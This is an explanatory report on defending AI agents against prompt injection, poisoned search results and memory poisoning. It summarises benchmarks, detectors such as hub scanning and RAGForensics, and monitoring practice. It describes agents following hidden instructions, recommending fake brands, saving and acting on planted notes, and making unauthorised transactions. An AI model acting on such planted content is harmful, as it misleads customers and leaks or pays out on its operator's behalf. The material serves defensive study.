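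The benchmark rates may also be too low. Astra's test used a fixed collection of attacks from competitions held months before the model's release, so the attackers could not have adapted them to Astra. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.1 show how much more an automated attacker can find than people do.

### Can the problem be solved?

In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Measured attack success rates have fallen a long way since then, but official statements are not much more encouraging. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The blog SuperAlign reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about fixes to the model itself, because current designs can't reliably separate data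 from instructions.

This is compatible with the low rates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Training can make agents rarely obey hidden instructions, but a rare failure is still serious if the agent can pay out money or send confidential files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore considers what hostile text can reach the agent separately from what the agent can access if it obeys that text. It warns against relying on the model's training or its prompt as the only defence.

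One way to limit the agent is to list the tools it may use for each task. To answer the question about the lamp, the help desk agent needs to search the policy documents and look up that customer's order. It doesn't need to send email or change an account. The software around the model should enforce the list, because a hijacked model could otherwise grant itself more tools.

Such a list can still permit harm, because, as Chu points out, a series of actions can be harmful even when each is authorised. An agent may have good reasons to read customer records and send email, but one that can do both can leak the records. The shop could disable email in any session in which the agent has read forum posts, or use labels like CaMeL's to control what an email may contain.

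Another limit is to require a person's approval before an important step. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to stop for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated workplaces, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). These tests used ambiguous requests and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about injection. A hijacked model might also ignore the policy, since the policy is just text in the prompt.

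A check outside the model avoids that weakness. Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url, which detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. The shop could similarly use software to hold any refund outside the 30-day period until an employee has read the policy page and approved the refund. This would stop improper payments both from a hijacked agent and from one that had mistakenly relied on the forum post.

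## What changes when an agent chooses its own searches and keeps a memory?

The help desk agent in the refund example has so far searched once and answered from five passages. Many agents instead read the first results and then decide what to look up next. If q₁ is the customer's question, R₁ is what the first search returns and M is the language model, then

q₂ = M(q₁, R₁), q₃ = M(q₁, R₁, q₂, R₂), and so on.

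A bad passage in R₁ can therefore influence every later search. Suppose a forum post claims that lamps fall under a 90-day "extended returns scheme", which doesn't exist. If the agent searches for that name, it will find only other posts by the same person, which will seem to confirm the claim. If it searches for the shop's refund policy, it will find the 30-day rule and can correct itself. If the agent had to plan all its searches before reading anything, the post couldn't steer them, but the agent could never follow up a useful lead.

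Searching more than once mostly helped in tests by Zou and colleagues and by Korn, where poisoned documents misled agents less often than systems that searched only once. Those tests used fixed collections of documents, but more recent ones use web pages.

### One unreliable page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 300 ordinary questions, 60 for each of five risks: hidden instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. For each question, a language model wrote one unreliable web page, which the researchers added after the genuine Google results. If an agent searched several times, they added the page only to the first set of results, so that the agent could find better sources later.

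They tried each model in three agent designs. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe answer.

| Design | How it searches | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | Once, using the user's exact words | 90.5% |
| Tool calling | When the model chooses to, up to three times | 77.8% |
| Deep research | Splits up the question, reviews the results and searches again, for up to three rounds | 57.4% |

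The 90.5% was the highest rate for any combination of model and design. Reasoning models generally did better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calling failed only 4.6% of the time. Misinformation was the most harmful of the five risks. GPT-5 with tool calling never followed a hidden instruction but was vulnerable to the other risks.

Dong and colleagues kept a question only if the small model Qwen3-8B gave the unsafe answer with the planted page and a safe one without it. Every page in the test had therefore already misled that model once, so these rates don't show how often a typical bad page misleads an agent.

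Deep research did well largely because it made more searches. When GPT-4.1-mini could make up to nine searches through tool calling, it often stopped early and failed 74% of the time. When the researchers forced it to make all nine, its failure rate fell to 37%, compared with 46% for deep research with nine searches. Operators might therefore get better results by requiring several searches before an important answer instead of only allowing them.

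A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. A separate check, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged each page before the agent read it, caught 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halved the failure rate. GPT-4.1-mini could recognise many bad pages when that was its only task, but it often relied on such pages when answering a question. Users might not notice when a bad page has affected an answer. An automated rater gave the tool-calling agents' answers an average of 92.2 out of 100 for apparent helpfulness with the bad page, and 91.4 without it.

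Dong and colleagues also studied real searches without planting any results. Of 8,933 highly ranked results for typical queries, 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. They then asked an agent 1,000 yes-or-no health questions, with and without search. Searching changed 46 answers, often because anecdotes and poor-quality pages made the agent more willing to accept risky or unproven treatments. The questions were obscure and had no settled answers, so searching would probably change a smaller share of answers to everyday health questions.

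### Do newer agents check what they find?

Dong and colleagues ran their tests in September and November 2025, and the leading laboratories have since replaced most of the models tested. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on shopping questions in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They cite a television investigation from March 2026 in which a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, was invented and fake reviews of it were spread online. Several chatbots then recommended it.

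Bi and colleagues likewise invented brands and planted pages about them among 72,039 real pages. Some planted pages only praised the brand, some put the praise in a review or buying guide, and some added apparent evidence such as ratings and certificates. The table shows how often three of the models recommended a fake brand after seeing a planted page about it.

| Model | Prompt | Bare claim | Review or guide | Apparent evidence |
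|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Standard | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| | With warning | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| | With warning | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Standard | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| | With warning | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

Warnings helped Claude and Kimi far more than they had helped the models in the older test, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all ten models, a warning raised the share of cases in which the agent looked for and read independent evidence about the brand from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three kinds of page, yet warned agents recommended the fake brand in 28.6% of cases after a bare claim and 38.6% after apparent evidence. Warned agents also used about a quarter more tokens.

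In a direct comparison, two models were less likely to recommend a fake brand when they searched repeatedly than when they read the results of a single search. They did not become clearly better at recognising what was wrong with the evidence. Repeated searching may help because the agent finds enough genuine products to leave the fake one out.

A false page can do more damage when it directly states an answer that the agent would otherwise have to work out from separate records. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this by adding one plausible document that gave a wrong answer. Although the true records were still available, accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for four models that had done well without the added document, and by 48 points for GPT-5.4 in a different agent design.

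### Notes that outlive their source

An agent with a memory can carry a mistake from one session to another. Suppose the help desk agent reads the false forum post in March and saves a note that customers can return lamps for 90 days. In April the shop deletes the post. In May the agent retrieves its note and promises another customer a refund, although no document in the corpus supports the note any more. Planting false information or instructions in an agent's memory is called memory poisoning.

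Some agents store separate facts and search them when needed. Others load a memory file at the start of every session, so a false line in the file reaches the model without ranking highly in any search. Agents on long tasks also write summaries of their earlier work and continue from those. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out that poisoning can affect stored skills as well as facts.

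Poisoned text can be harder to recognise once an agent has summarised it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that rewrites outside text in its own words may drop the suspicious wording and the source but keep the part that will later trigger an action. The resulting note then looks like something the agent learned for itself.

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to agents with five kinds of memory, testing each kind with four language models. The agents saved the planted information about 98% of the time and later acted on it about 60% of the time. Tools for detecting prompt injection helped little. One caught none of the planted texts, and GPT-5.4-mini, when asked to look for injections, caught 85% of those phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as facts or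 polite requests.

Dash and colleagues found that saving and retrieving a lot helps an agent with long tasks but also exposes it to poisoning. Saving less would therefore reduce the risk, but it could also make the agent worse at those tasks.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

The web searches by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues could not count attempts to plant text in assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) provided a partial count after reviewing 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company or website favourably.

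Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 companies were real businesses, including health and financial services, and free tools made the buttons easy to add. In *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild* (de Wet, 2026), the maker of one such tool said that "remember" was never meant to be coercive.

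Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Still, if one click lets a company add to an assistant's memory, the company could influence the assistant's advice for months. Microsoft advises users to check their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

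### Labels and confirmation

The most obvious protection is to record where each note came from and limit what the agent may do with notes from outside. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how well this works and what drawbacks it has. The test simulated 60 sessions of an office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports, and used documents to plant 150 false notes for each of six models.

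In one version, the software labelled each note as trusted or untrusted and showed the label to the model. In another, it also enforced the labels by preventing the agent from paying money or sending data based on an untrusted note until the user had seen the source and confirmed the detail. The last two columns show the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack.

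| Model | Attack success, no protection | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Unaided, no protection | Unaided, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 86% |

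Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models but had little effect on Llama. Enforcement is safer than relying on labels, because an operator may not know how well they work on a given model, and an update can change that.

Enforcement required the user to step in on 15 of 105 requests (14%) with every model, because the number depended on the facts rather than the model. Each run had 15 genuine details that arrived only from outside, such as a supplier's new bank account, and the user had to deal with each one once. The software then stored the detail as the user's own statement, so the user didn't have to deal with it again.

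Enforcement also kept trusted and untrusted notes apart, which mattered because agents periodically merge notes on the same subject. When the software merged a user's statement with an outside note, the merged note became untrusted, and careful models asked the user the same question again. When notes were labeled but not kept apart, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 75% of requests unaided.

Untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. Expiry limits how long a false note can stay in memory, but it also deletes useful facts, and the share of requests for which a needed detail was missing rose by one to four percentage points. Labels also made cleanup easier. When Motwani withdrew the bad documents at the end of each run, every false note derived from them disappeared, whereas 67 to 93% of the saved false notes remained without labels.

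The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. Real users may approve requests without reading them. In a test where the simulated user approved half of the bad requests, attack success with Llama rose to 15%. The design also trusts anything that arrives as user input, so it would probably treat the text behind a "Summarize with AI" button as the user's own request. Asking the user before saving any lasting preference would help in that case.

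Two related designs make the labels harder to lose. In *MemLineage* (2026), the user, agent or tool that writes a note signs it with a cryptographic key. Under the rules in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a note based on untrusted text stays untrusted no matter how the agent rewrites it.

### Checking notes before saving them

An agent can also judge each note before saving it. Torres and colleagues built a system, AM-Sentry, that treats facts and rules differently. Its middle setting calculates

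vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

In AM-Sentry, type ranges from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and origin ranges from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. AM-Sentry rejects anything that scores 0.6 or higher. An instruction in a stranger's email, with an origin of 0.2, scores 0.8, while the same instruction from the user scores 0.

A fact always scores 0 on this measure, so it can't stop a note that states a false refund period. AM-Sentry's second score combines usefulness and reliability but gives usefulness more weight. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the middle setting still let through at least 70% of the planted notes.

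The strictest setting also checks whether a note contradicts others and whether anyone could verify it. Combined with a second check when the agent retrieves a note, this setting cut overall attack success to below 12% with three models and to 20% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. The agents did their ordinary work almost as well as before, but Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the checks.

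Some notes are not yet harmful when the agent saves them, so they are hard to judge at that point. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,227 cases of three kinds. The table shows how often the planted notes changed the agent's behaviour as intended.

| Protection | One openly false note | Several notes that mislead only together | A note that matters only in a certain situation | All cases |
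|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Preferring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Several protections combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check stopped most openly false notes. It did worse with the other two kinds because it ran on each note when the agent saved it, before the other notes or the situation that made the note harmful had appeared. Combining protections worked best and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point when there was no attack, but about one attack in ten still succeeded.

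### Separate memories for users and tasks

If the help desk agent keeps one memory for everyone, a customer can tell it that lamps have a 90-day refund period, and the agent may repeat this to others. MINJA, an attack published in 2025, plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary conversation alone. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's reported success rates, over 95% for planting a record and 70% for the whole attack, came from idealised conditions.

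Keeping a separate memory for each customer would confine such a note to the person who supplied it. Separating memory by task would keep a note made during a product search from influencing a payment. The measurements in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* support separation as a way to keep notes private, but they don't show how much it reduces poisoning. Separating memory by customer also prevents the agent from using what it learned from one customer to help the next.

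### Tracking suspicion across steps

Suppose the help desk agent reads a forum post with an unfamiliar email address, looks up a customer's records, and then drafts a message to that address. A filter that judges each step separately might approve all three.

Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, propose MMA-RAG-T, in which a separate "trust agent" keeps a running estimate of whether someone is attacking the system. In theory, it would update its belief at each step t by Bayes' rule:

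bₜ(s′) ∝ O(oₜ | s′, aₜ₋₁) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s)

Here bₜ(s′) is the probability of state s′, such as "under attack", after observation oₜ. O is the chance of seeing that observation in that state, T is the chance of moving from state s to s′, and aₜ₋₁ is the trust agent's previous action.

Suppose the initial probability of an attack is 5%, and that whether there is an attack doesn't change along the way. Suppose also that the three events are independent, and that each is four times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, 16:19 and 64:19, so the probability rises from 5% to 17% after the first event, 46% after the second and 77% after the third. Any one of the events alone would have raised it only to 17%, which is too low to justify stopping the agent.

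Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for ordinary text, so MMA-RAG-T uses a language model to keep a short written summary of the suspicions so far. It updates the summary at up to five checkpoints: the user's request, the agent's choice of action, the retrieved documents, the output of tools and the final answer. At each checkpoint, it lets the material through, removes the suspicious part or stops the task.

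Singh and colleagues tested the system on 43,774 attacks, with GPT-4o as the main model.

| Attack | No protection | With MMA-RAG-T | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved text | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.87-fold |
| Text in images, extracted by software | 22.3% | 2.0% | 11.15-fold |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% | 1.84-fold |
| Hostile requests from the user | 59.0% | 4.1% | 14.39-fold |
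| Steering the agent to the wrong tool | 82.1% | 63.5% | 1.29-fold |
| Corrupting the agent's reasoning over several turns | 48.5% | 8.9% | 5.45-fold |

The main result, an average 6.5-fold reduction, is the mean of the last column. A few large values raise it, and the largest is for attacks by hostile users rather than attacks through retrieval. The average attack success rate fell from about 50% to 17%, a threefold reduction. The system barely helped when the attack steered the agent to the wrong tool, because the resulting steps looked legitimate. Singh and colleagues recommend handling those attacks with fixed rules about which tools the agent may use.

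A further experiment tested whether the running summary matters. With all five checkpoints in place, attacks using instructions in retrieved text succeeded 56.7% of the time without the summary and 30.3% with it. This supports the main idea, although 30.3% is nearly twice the 15.7% reported for the same kind of attack in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The trust agent raised the average response time from 2.6 to 8.6 seconds, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the trust agent's instructions might get past it. The retrieved texts in their test carried instructions rather than plain false facts, so the results are little evidence of how it would handle a forum post that just gives the wrong refund period. The summary covers only the current request, so it would not connect a note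 the agent saved in March with a refund in May.

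## What does monitoring of retrieval involve?

Monitoring retrieval means keeping a lasting record of the agent's searches, checking it for unusual changes and deciding how to respond to them. The shop would need such a record to connect a forum post from March with a refund in May.

### What a useful record holds

Suppose a manager learns that the agent has promised several refunds after the 30-day limit. The manager needs to know what the agent searched for, which passages it received and what it did next. Anyone tracing a wrong answer back to its source document also starts with these details.

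OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. The table compares the details the manager needs with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and its wider list, *Gen AI*.

| What to record | In the lamp case | OpenTelemetry's field |
|---|---|---|
| Search text | "refund lamp six weeks" | Query text, off by default |
| Who searched | The help desk agent, in this customer's session | Agent and conversation identifiers |
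| Document and version | A forum post, as edited on 3 March | Document identifier, off by default; no version |
| Source | The customer forum | Identifier of the data source |
| Rank and score | Second, with a similarity of 0.87 | Score, off by default |
| Filters applied | The customer's permissions; one duplicate removed | None |
| Answer or action | A refund promised | Model output and details of tool calls, off by default |

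The version matters because the author could edit the post after it had misled the agent, and its identifier would stay the same. The shop could store a hash, a short code computed from the text, to show whether the post had changed. The source field can also be too coarse, because policy pages and forum posts kept in one index may share a data source identifier. The log would then not show that the agent had started to rely on the forum. The shop can add its own fields for these details. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development, so the standard fields may change.

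The American non-profit MITRE gives broader advice in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It recommends logging a model's inputs and outputs and, for agents, the intermediate steps, data access, tool use and the agent's identity. ATLAS links this logging to prompt injection, malicious tool calls and data theft. Its logging entry does not list RAG poisoning. For that, ATLAS recommends checking retrieved documents before the model reads them. This makes sense, because a log can clearly show an agent emailing customer records to a stranger, while a false refund period looks like any other answer.

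The log should record a document's identity from the index, not from the retrieved text. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes attacks in which an ordinary entry contains text that the model treats as a separate document, possibly with its own false title, author and date. The false document has no entry of its own, so monitoring tools can miss it and nobody can delete it directly.

### Which changes deserve attention

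Anyone reviewing a log of thousands of searches needs to know what to look for. The table lists changes that could be signs of poisoning, though each can also have innocent causes.

| Change | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that watching for it works |
|---|---|---|
| A new document suddenly ranks first for a common question | The shop has published a better answer | Only recommended |
| One document turns up for many unrelated questions | It is a general page, such as a list of contacts | Tested in two studies |
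| The agent starts to rely on different sources | A new product that only the forum discusses | Only recommended |
| An action follows an unfamiliar source | A new supplier | Partly tested |
| An agent's memory changes unusually often | A long task with many notes | Only recommended |

The shop could check for the first change by running a fixed list of common questions every night and comparing the top five results with the previous night's. If a forum post had displaced the terms of sale in the results for refund questions, an employee could read the post the next morning.

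The fourth change has been partly tested. MMA-RAG-T tracks suspicious events across the steps of a single request, but Singh and colleagues did not test whether a log covering months of requests would reveal more. The last comes from MITRE, which recommends watching for unusually frequent updates to an agent's memory and for notes that the agent repeatedly writes on its own.

### Counting how often a document appears

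Hub documents, which appear in the results for an unusually large number of unrelated queries, are the best-studied case. An attacker who plants one can reach many users with a single text. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which one hub, built using only 100 queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

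To find hubs, the software runs a set of sample queries and counts how often each document appears among the k nearest:

count(d) = number of sample queries q for which d ∈ R(q, D)

Here R(q, D) is again the set of top k documents for query q from corpus D. Each query returns k documents, so with Q sample queries and N documents, the average count per document is Qk/N. For 10,000 queries, 20 results per query and 5,000 documents, the average is 40.

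The software then needs to decide which counts are unusually high. An ordinary z-score divides a count's distance from the mean by the standard deviation, but a large hub raises both of those and so partly hides itself. A robust score uses medians instead:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the document's count, and MAD (median absolute deviation) is the median distance of the counts from their median. For normally distributed data, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation.

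Suppose seven documents have counts of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 60. The median is 4. The distances from it are 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3 and 56, so the MAD is 2. The last document's score is

z = (60 − 4) / (1.4826 × 2) ≈ 18.9

The count of 60 would have an ordinary z-score of only about 2.4, because it raises the mean to 11.9 and the standard deviation to 19.8.

The formula needs an adjustment for large collections. If 10,000 queries each return 20 results from a million passages, they retrieve at most 200,000 different passages, so at least 80% of the passages have a count of zero. The median and the MAD are then both zero, so computing the score would mean dividing by zero. One method in Pathak and Sharma's *When Global Gating Is Enough* (2026) avoids this by setting a minimum value for the denominator.

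### Scanning for hubs

The Adversarial Hubness Detector, an open-source tool developed mainly at Cisco, scans an existing index. Its sample queries are the embeddings of randomly chosen documents and the centres of groups of similar documents, plus real queries if the operator has them. A document scores higher for ranking near the top or lying very close to the query than for just appearing in the results.

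The detector combines the robust score with several other signals. One is the spread of a document's appearances across groups of queries, measured by entropy from 0 (all in one group) to 1 (evenly spread). An ordinary refund page appears mostly for questions about refunds, so its spread is low. General-purpose hubs in the tests had a spread of 0.92. The detector also checks whether small changes to the queries alter a document's count, and whether the collection contains near-copies of it.

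Habler and colleagues measured the results under an alert budget, the share of the collection that people have time to review. They planted ten hubs in each of two image collections of about 5,000 items. In each collection, the ten highest-scoring items, a budget of 0.2%, included nine of the hubs. The top 20, or 0.4%, included all ten, but half of those items were harmless. In a collection of 5,005 financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

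These tests were small, and the planted hubs were embeddings optimised directly by software. An attacker who can only write text has to find words that produce a similar embedding, which is harder. The simulated attacker also did not adapt to the detector.

Hubs aimed at a single subject were harder to find. When a collection contained ten of them and 15 harmless general hubs, a scan of the whole collection limited to ten alerts found none of the ten, because every alert went to a harmless hub. A scan that used only queries about the targeted subject found all ten. The shop might therefore run separate scans for refunds, deliveries and repairs.

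Habler and colleagues ran the detector on a million MS-MARCO passages with no planted hubs. Every passage scored below 10, so a threshold of 10 would have raised no false alarms. The planted hubs in the earlier tests had scored 13 to 17, but those tests used much smaller collections, so the gap between planted and ordinary passages might be narrower in a large collection under attack.

### The window between scans

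If the shop scans its index every Sunday, a hub added on Monday can affect answers for six days. Pathak and Sharma call this period an exposure window and propose testing each document before it enters the index. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) studies poisoning in collections that take in documents continuously, and notes that existing systems for keeping such collections up to date do not model this window.

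Pathak and Sharma's test works as follows:

1. The software keeps a list of sentinel queries, a fixed set of sample questions. For each one, it records the similarity of the tenth-best document in the index.
2. When a new document arrives, the software counts the sentinel queries for which it would enter the top ten.
3. It divides this count by the number of sentinel queries. If the result is above a threshold, it holds the document in quarantine for review. Otherwise it indexes the document and updates the recorded similarities.

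In the main experiment, Pathak and Sharma used 100,000 documents and 5,571 sentinel queries. They set the threshold at 0.0007, or about four sentinel queries, so that about 1% of ordinary documents would exceed it. The attacker's target queries did not overlap with the sentinels.

| Kind of document | Share quarantined |
|---|---|
| Hubs planted directly as embeddings | 100% at the main setting |
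| Hubs written as text | 91% on average, 79% to 100% over five runs |
| Random documents from the collection | 1.2% |
| Overviews and definitions | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia articles | 0% |
| Natural hubs, the 1% of documents that appear most often | 86% |

The test added about 3% to the time needed to index a document. The text hubs were strings of valid but unnatural wording, so the 91% does not show how well the test would catch a fluent hub. With one of five embedding models, the test caught only 58% of the hubs aimed at a single subject.

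The last row of the table is the most awkward for an operator. Natural hubs make up 1% of the collection, so quarantining 86% of them affects 0.86% of all documents. The overall quarantine rate for random documents was 1.2%, which implies that about seven in ten false alarms concern the documents that turn up most often. At the shop, one such document might be a new version of the refund policy. Pathak and Sharma conclude that the count alone can't separate natural hubs from planted ones, and they suggest checking provenance. A reviewer could quickly approve the refund policy if the shop's policy team had signed it.

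The two studies disagree about whether to check each subject separately. Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from doing so, because a document that ranked highly across one subject usually ranked highly for other queries too. The exception was an isolated subject with only 50 queries, where a hub could escape both kinds of check. They also recommend keeping a periodic scan as a backstop, since a hub might target questions unlike any of the sentinels.

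Neither method is meant to catch a document that targets one question. A forum post promising 90-day refunds appears for questions about refunds, as other posts about refunds do, so its count looks normal. The PoisonedRAG texts were not hubs either, since they rarely appeared for questions the attacker had not targeted. The shop's nightly list of common questions might catch such a text, but only if one of them was close to the attacker's question.

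### Why most alerts are false

Like a classifier for hidden instructions, a detector of poisoned passages raises mostly false alarms when few passages are poisoned. Suppose the shop's agent retrieves a million passages in a year, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 98% of poisoned passages with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 98 poisoned passages and about 10,000 clean ones. These rates are the headline figures for RevPRAG, although RevPRAG checks answers rather than passages.

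True alerts: 100 × 0.98 = 98

False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Only about one alert in 103 is for a poisoned passage, and the rest are for harmless ones. An employee who spent two minutes on each alert would need 337 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to review them all. After seeing so many false alarms, the employee might start to dismiss alerts without reading them carefully.

The table shows how a higher threshold might change this workload. The first row repeats the example, and the other two use invented rates.

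| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 98 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |

The last row may be the best one for an organization with a single part-time reviewer, who can read 160 alerts in a year, although it misses 40 poisoned passages. An alert budget applies the same reasoning but starts with the number of alerts that people can review. With a budget, the list of alerts is always full, even when the collection is clean, so a high place on the list is not evidence of an attack.

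The shop can also reduce the work without changing the threshold. If one FAQ entry causes 500 of the false alerts, the software can group them so an employee can clear them all with one review. The software could also require a second warning sign before alerting anyone. If a second detector had the same rates and made its errors independently, requiring both to raise an alert would leave 96 true alerts and 100 false ones. Real detectors often share weaknesses, so the gain would probably be smaller.

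A threshold that works for one collection may also fail for another. In exploratory tests, *Semantic Chameleon* found that the difficulty of detecting poison varied 13- to 62-fold between collections. Even the most consistent signal varied 3.7-fold. Operators should therefore set the threshold using their own clean documents and recheck it whenever the collection changes substantially.

### Responses short of blocking

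With so many false alarms, automatic blocking would often remove useful passages, and losing the refund policy could do more harm than the attack.

The mildest response to an alert is to record it and leave the results unchanged, which suits weak signals. If several weak alerts later involve the same forum account, an employee can review all its posts together.

The next step is to let the agent answer but limit what it can do. MITRE recommends restricting an agent's tools once untrusted data enters its context, or requiring the user to confirm their use, with stricter rules for actions that could do more harm. At the shop, the agent could still tell a customer where to find the refund policy, but an employee would have to approve any payment. This limits the damage from a missed attack and inconveniences few customers, because few questions end in a payment. It doesn't stop the agent from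 giving a customer false information.

The software can also move a suspicious document down the ranking. Habler and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from its similarity score, so that it appears only when better matches are scarce. They expect little effect on ordinary results but report no test of this. A penalty would help least with obscure questions, because a planted document might be the only close match.

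Quarantining the document suits strong alerts about sources that outsiders can edit, such as the forum. For an official page, the shop could restore the last approved version in the meantime, so that the agent still has a policy to quote. MITRE similarly recommends that operators keep a history of known good versions of agents' memories, and quarantine suspicious notes or roll them back. Permanent deletion can wait until someone has confirmed the problem, since the document is also evidence of how the attack worked.

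How much review each response needs depends on what the agent can do. MITRE suggests little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and approval by several people for actions with serious consequences. The shop might spot-check ordinary answers, require one employee to approve a late refund and require two to approve a large one.

### The privacy cost of keeping queries

Customers may put names, addresses, order numbers or medical details into their questions, and an agent may copy these into its searches. OpenTelemetry marks query text as possibly sensitive, one reason its conventions leave it out by default. The project also cites storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules. The technicians who maintain the shop's software may need response times and errors, but they have no reason to read customers' messages. A log that includes the retrieved passages creates another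 copy of confidential documents, and anyone who can read the log can bypass the permissions on the originals.

Deleting all logs quickly would protect privacy but weaken monitoring. If the shop erased its logs after 30 days, it could not find out in May which forum post the agent had read in March. It could instead delete the query text after a few weeks and keep the document identifiers, versions, ranks and scores for longer. The shop could then still detect a shift in sources or a sudden rise in one document's appearances, but it could not tell whether the queries behind the rise were related.

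Scanning for hubs doesn't require customers' questions. In their tests, Habler and colleagues drew the sample queries only from the documents. Real questions could make the scan more accurate, because customers may ask about things the documents hardly cover. But the shop could write a few hundred typical questions itself instead of storing customers' messages.

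## Can a wrong answer be traced back to the document that caused it?

Suppose a manager at the shop learns in May that the help desk agent promised a refund in April to a customer who had bought her lamp six weeks earlier. To find the cause, the manager needs a log of the passages the agent retrieved for that question, in the versions that existed at the time. In *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), the record also includes the boundaries of each chunk and the exact text the model read.

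With that record, the manager could read the five passages and might well spot the false one. Tracing software helps when there are many wrong answers to investigate, or when other planted passages rank just below the top five.

### Asking which passages support the answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It works in four steps:

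1. It retrieves the k passages closest to the question.
2. It shows a language model each passage separately and asks whether the passage tries to lead to the reported answer. The prompt tells the model to ignore its own knowledge and not to consider whether the answer is true.
3. It removes each passage that gets a yes, then searches again without them.
4. It stops when k passages have got a no.

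In the lamp case, the reported answer is "Yes, within 90 days" and k is five. The search might go like this:

| Round | Passages retrieved | Removed | Clean passages so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forum posts A, B and C, policy page, FAQ entry | A, B and C | 2 |
| 2 | Policy page, FAQ entry, terms of sale, support note, forum post D | D | 4 |
| 3 | Policy page, FAQ entry, terms of sale, support note, delivery page | None | 5 |

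The agent never read post D, which ranked eighth in the original search. But if the manager had deleted only posts A, B and C, post D would have moved into the top five and might have misled the next customer.

The tests of RAGForensics covered three attacks on three datasets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted passages per question. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagging 0.4% to 2.7% of the clean ones. When the simulated attacker tried to deceive the model that judged the passages, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted ones.

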